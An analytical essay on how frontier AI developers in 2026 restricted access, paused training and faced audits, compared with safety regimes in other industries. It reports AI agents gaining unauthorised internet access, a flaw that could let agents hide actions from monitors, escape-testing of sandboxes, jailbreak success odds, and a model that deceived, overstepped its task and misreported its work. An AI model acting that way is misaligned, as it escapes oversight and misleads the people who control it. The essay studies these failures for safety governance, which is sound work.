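OpenAI now wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body's rules could become good practice if people outside the three companies had a real say in them and a regulator endorsed them. IEC 61508 also draws heavily on the judgement of the industries that use it, but HSE made its own decision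 to use it as a benchmark.

The content of the rules would matter as much as who writes them. OpenAI already requires its own teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An inspector can check compliance with that rule, but can't check a requirement for "adequate safeguards" in the same way. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies show such safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, but left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

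OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Until a regulator recognises a standard, a safeguard that one developer uses is the best available evidence of what is practicable. Nuclear licensees already have to justify leaving out a check that others use. By the same reasoning, once Anthropic runs a biological filter on its public models, a competitor with a similarly capable model would need a good reason not to do the same.

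## Restricted access and halted training at frontier AI companies

One developer's safeguards may be evidence of what its competitors could practicably do, and there were many examples in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group, and the company halted training more than once while it repaired its safeguards. Operators of self-driving shuttles do something similar when they keep a vehicle within its operational design domain or take it off the road.

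### Limits on who may use a capability

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. It slowed the model's development because of that doubt, without waiting for a probability estimate. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

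OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company planned to release the model anyway. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by security defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers would get a version with stricter safeguards, including refusal training and programs that screen for misuse. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Anthropic has similarly released one model under two levels of safeguards.

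OpenAI's safeguards have to deal with two dangers, a malicious user and a model that exceeds its instructions. Each needs its own boundary:

| | Self-driving shuttle | Malicious user of Astra | Astra exceeding its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Stated roads, speeds and weather | Requests allowed for that class of account | The task the user authorised |
| Who detects a breach | Instruments on the vehicle | Screening programs and later review | Programs that check the model's reasoning and actions |
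| Safe stop | Slow down and stop | Refuse the request | Pause and ask the user, or end the task |

A shuttle's limits are easier to enforce than a model's because hazards such as fog do not deliberately evade the sensor, whereas an attacker can open a second account or borrow a trusted one. A speed cap also prevents crashes above that speed, but a restricted model still has its dangerous ability, and the safeguards around it may fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once, and the other safeguards would then have to stop them.

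A shuttle that stops in fog has usually done no harm, but stopping a model after it has written a working attack does not take the attack back. The model's safeguard also has to act on suspicion, before the user receives the answer. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Restriction can therefore leave some flaws unrepaired for longer, much as grounding a helicopter can put soldiers on a dangerous road.

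Each time shuttle developers widen their limits, they are supposed to show again that the limits are adequate. In its September announcement, OpenAI promised wider access for defenders but named no test result that would justify it. A useful condition would be that outside testers make a set number of determined attempts to misuse the model and none succeed.

### What OpenAI halted

In 2026, AI agents being tested accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. The best-known incident, in July, affected the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then held back several kinds of work, mostly reinforcement learning.

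| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, in the summer | It strengthened its research environments and monitored more of its work |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | It put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | It cut off internet access, tested its defences and fixed the flaws it found |
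| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | The model has to meet OpenAI's standard for release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that during the summer the company used smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour before restarting the largest run. This resembles starting a shuttle service at low speed.

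Despite the summer conditions, another research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Either the alert was not serious enough to trigger the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had set by August, or the teams missed the deadline by a wide margin.

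OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research tasks don't each need their own off switch. That is a better design than the Airspeeder's kill switch, which needed a working radio link. But 35 seconds is a small part of a delay measured in hours, and it excludes the time people take to give the order. The Civil Aviation Authority's Airspeeder calculation also left out this human delay.

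Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest claim, and fixing the flaws that a test finds gives little evidence of how many remain. OpenAI could have kept testing the repaired system until, say, 300 independent attempts in a row had failed, restarting the count after any new escape. That would support an escape rate below 1% per attempt with 95% confidence.

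On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

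### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle longer tasks with less help from people. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint adds that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within authorised limits.

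Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. In simulated tests of whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. They show how little one set of tests establishes about a model's behaviour in another setting, and why a safety record does not carry over from one version to the next.

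OpenAI treated its release standard as a limit and, in HSE's terms, placed GPT-6.1 Astra in the intolerable region. It published no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard to the next one.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident cost between $4m and $15m. The estimate excludes the costs of staff, delayed revenue and any advantage lost to competitors, which are probably much larger.

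A company that doesn't know the risk can still work out roughly how large it would have to be to justify the pause. In an invented example, a two-week pause costs £200m, the accident to be avoided would do £10bn of damage, and the disproportion factor is 10. The company must then pause if doing so cuts the chance of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points.

Pausing training for two weeks removes only the risk of an accident during that time, because the company could have made most of the same repairs while training continued. If continued training carries a 1% chance of the accident each year, the chance over two weeks is about 1 in 2,600, and avoiding it is worth £3.8m. The pause then costs 52 times its benefit, and the company may refuse it. At 10% a year the ratio is 5.2 and the company must pause. The decision changes at about 5% a year.

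On these figures, a company that pauses voluntarily is acting as if it thought the annual risk was at least 5%, or as if it valued safety more highly than the law requires. Alternatively, the harm might be far greater than £10bn, the pause might cost little because staff can use the computers for other research, or some repairs might be impossible while the system is running. If OpenAI published even a rough version of this reasoning, outsiders could see which explanation applied.

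### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Competition affects companies' decisions about whether to halt training. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

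The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make the world much safer. In the case with a 10% annual risk, the pause cost 5.2 times its benefit. If competitors kept going and 80% of the risk the company avoided reappeared elsewhere, the benefit would fall to a fifth and the ratio would rise to 26, so the company could refuse to pause. By pausing, the company might also lose its influence over how the industry develops.

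This argument applies to some risks better than others. A competitor might supply the same dangerous knowledge to the same customers, so holding back a release could achieve little. But if a company's own agents might break into a hospital's computers, pausing them protects the hospital from them whatever anyone else does. OpenAI's summer pauses were largely about the second kind of risk.

If three developers each refuse to stop because the other two will not, none of them stops, even if all three would prefer a joint pause. Each company would also be judging its own lead, which it has a commercial reason to underestimate. HSE does not accept a firm's finances as a reason to omit a safety measure, and a mine owner could hardly have defended an unsupported roof by saying that the mine next door had one too.

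The title of an article on the change in the AI publication Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, proved premature when OpenAI paused within six months. But OpenAI paused after its agents had reached someone else's systems, whereas the old Anthropic commitment was meant to work before anything went wrong. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a better precedent, the August decision to slow Astra because of test results before release. This was possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks.

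### Who can refuse the risk

The armed forces make a named person responsible for each risk, and that person can refuse to accept it. Most of the outside bodies that now monitor frontier AI companies can only report their findings.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, supervising agency or detailed standard for the auditors to apply.

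The board committee is the layer closest to a duty holder. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the committee reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs. A committee that can insist on a repair can in practice delay a release, if it hears about the problem in time and the rest of the board supports it. But its members also owe duties to the company, which loses money during a delay.

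An outside auditor of an AI developer has less power than a financial auditor or a nuclear inspector. Company accounts matter to investors partly because an auditor can refuse to approve them, and the operator of the Sizewell B nuclear power station could not load fuel until inspectors had approved its safety case. An AI developer does not need an auditor's approval to train or release a model, so a critical report has an effect only if managers, customers or a court act on it.

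OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators follow the same pattern. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will get access to internal models, code and staff, which should make their reports much better informed.

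Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years, but the developer remains responsible for safety (RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). Anthropic suggests that a shared industry fund or governments may eventually fund independent evaluation. That would be an improvement, because an evaluator that depends on one developer's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings.

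| Body | What it can do | Can it refuse a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Approve, veto or pause training and release | Yes |
| Board committee | Review audits and insist on repairs | Yes, if the board supports it |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Test safeguards and report weaknesses | No |
| Federal government, under the accord | Meet the companies and encourage progress | No |
| State attorney general | Sue, and ask a judge to order changes | Only through a court |

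The accord's arrangements are still being set up. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in early December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, two days after signing, so the accord played little part in the year's most important decisions.

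State law can compel companies more strongly. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests and that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80. He called the company a public nuisance, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims yet. If a court grants an order, someone outside the company will have refused a risk on the public's behalf, although only after the incidents that prompted the case.

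OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation (OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*). The amendment would make one of OpenAI's own safeguards compulsory for its competitors, reducing the competitive disadvantage of using it. An inspector could check whether the monitoring was running, but the company would still decide whether to continue training.

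Governments have preferred to describe the responsibility as shared. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint statement published on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is a reasonable account of the problem as a whole, since no company controls what the others release, but it applies poorly to a particular training run, which one company starts and can stop.
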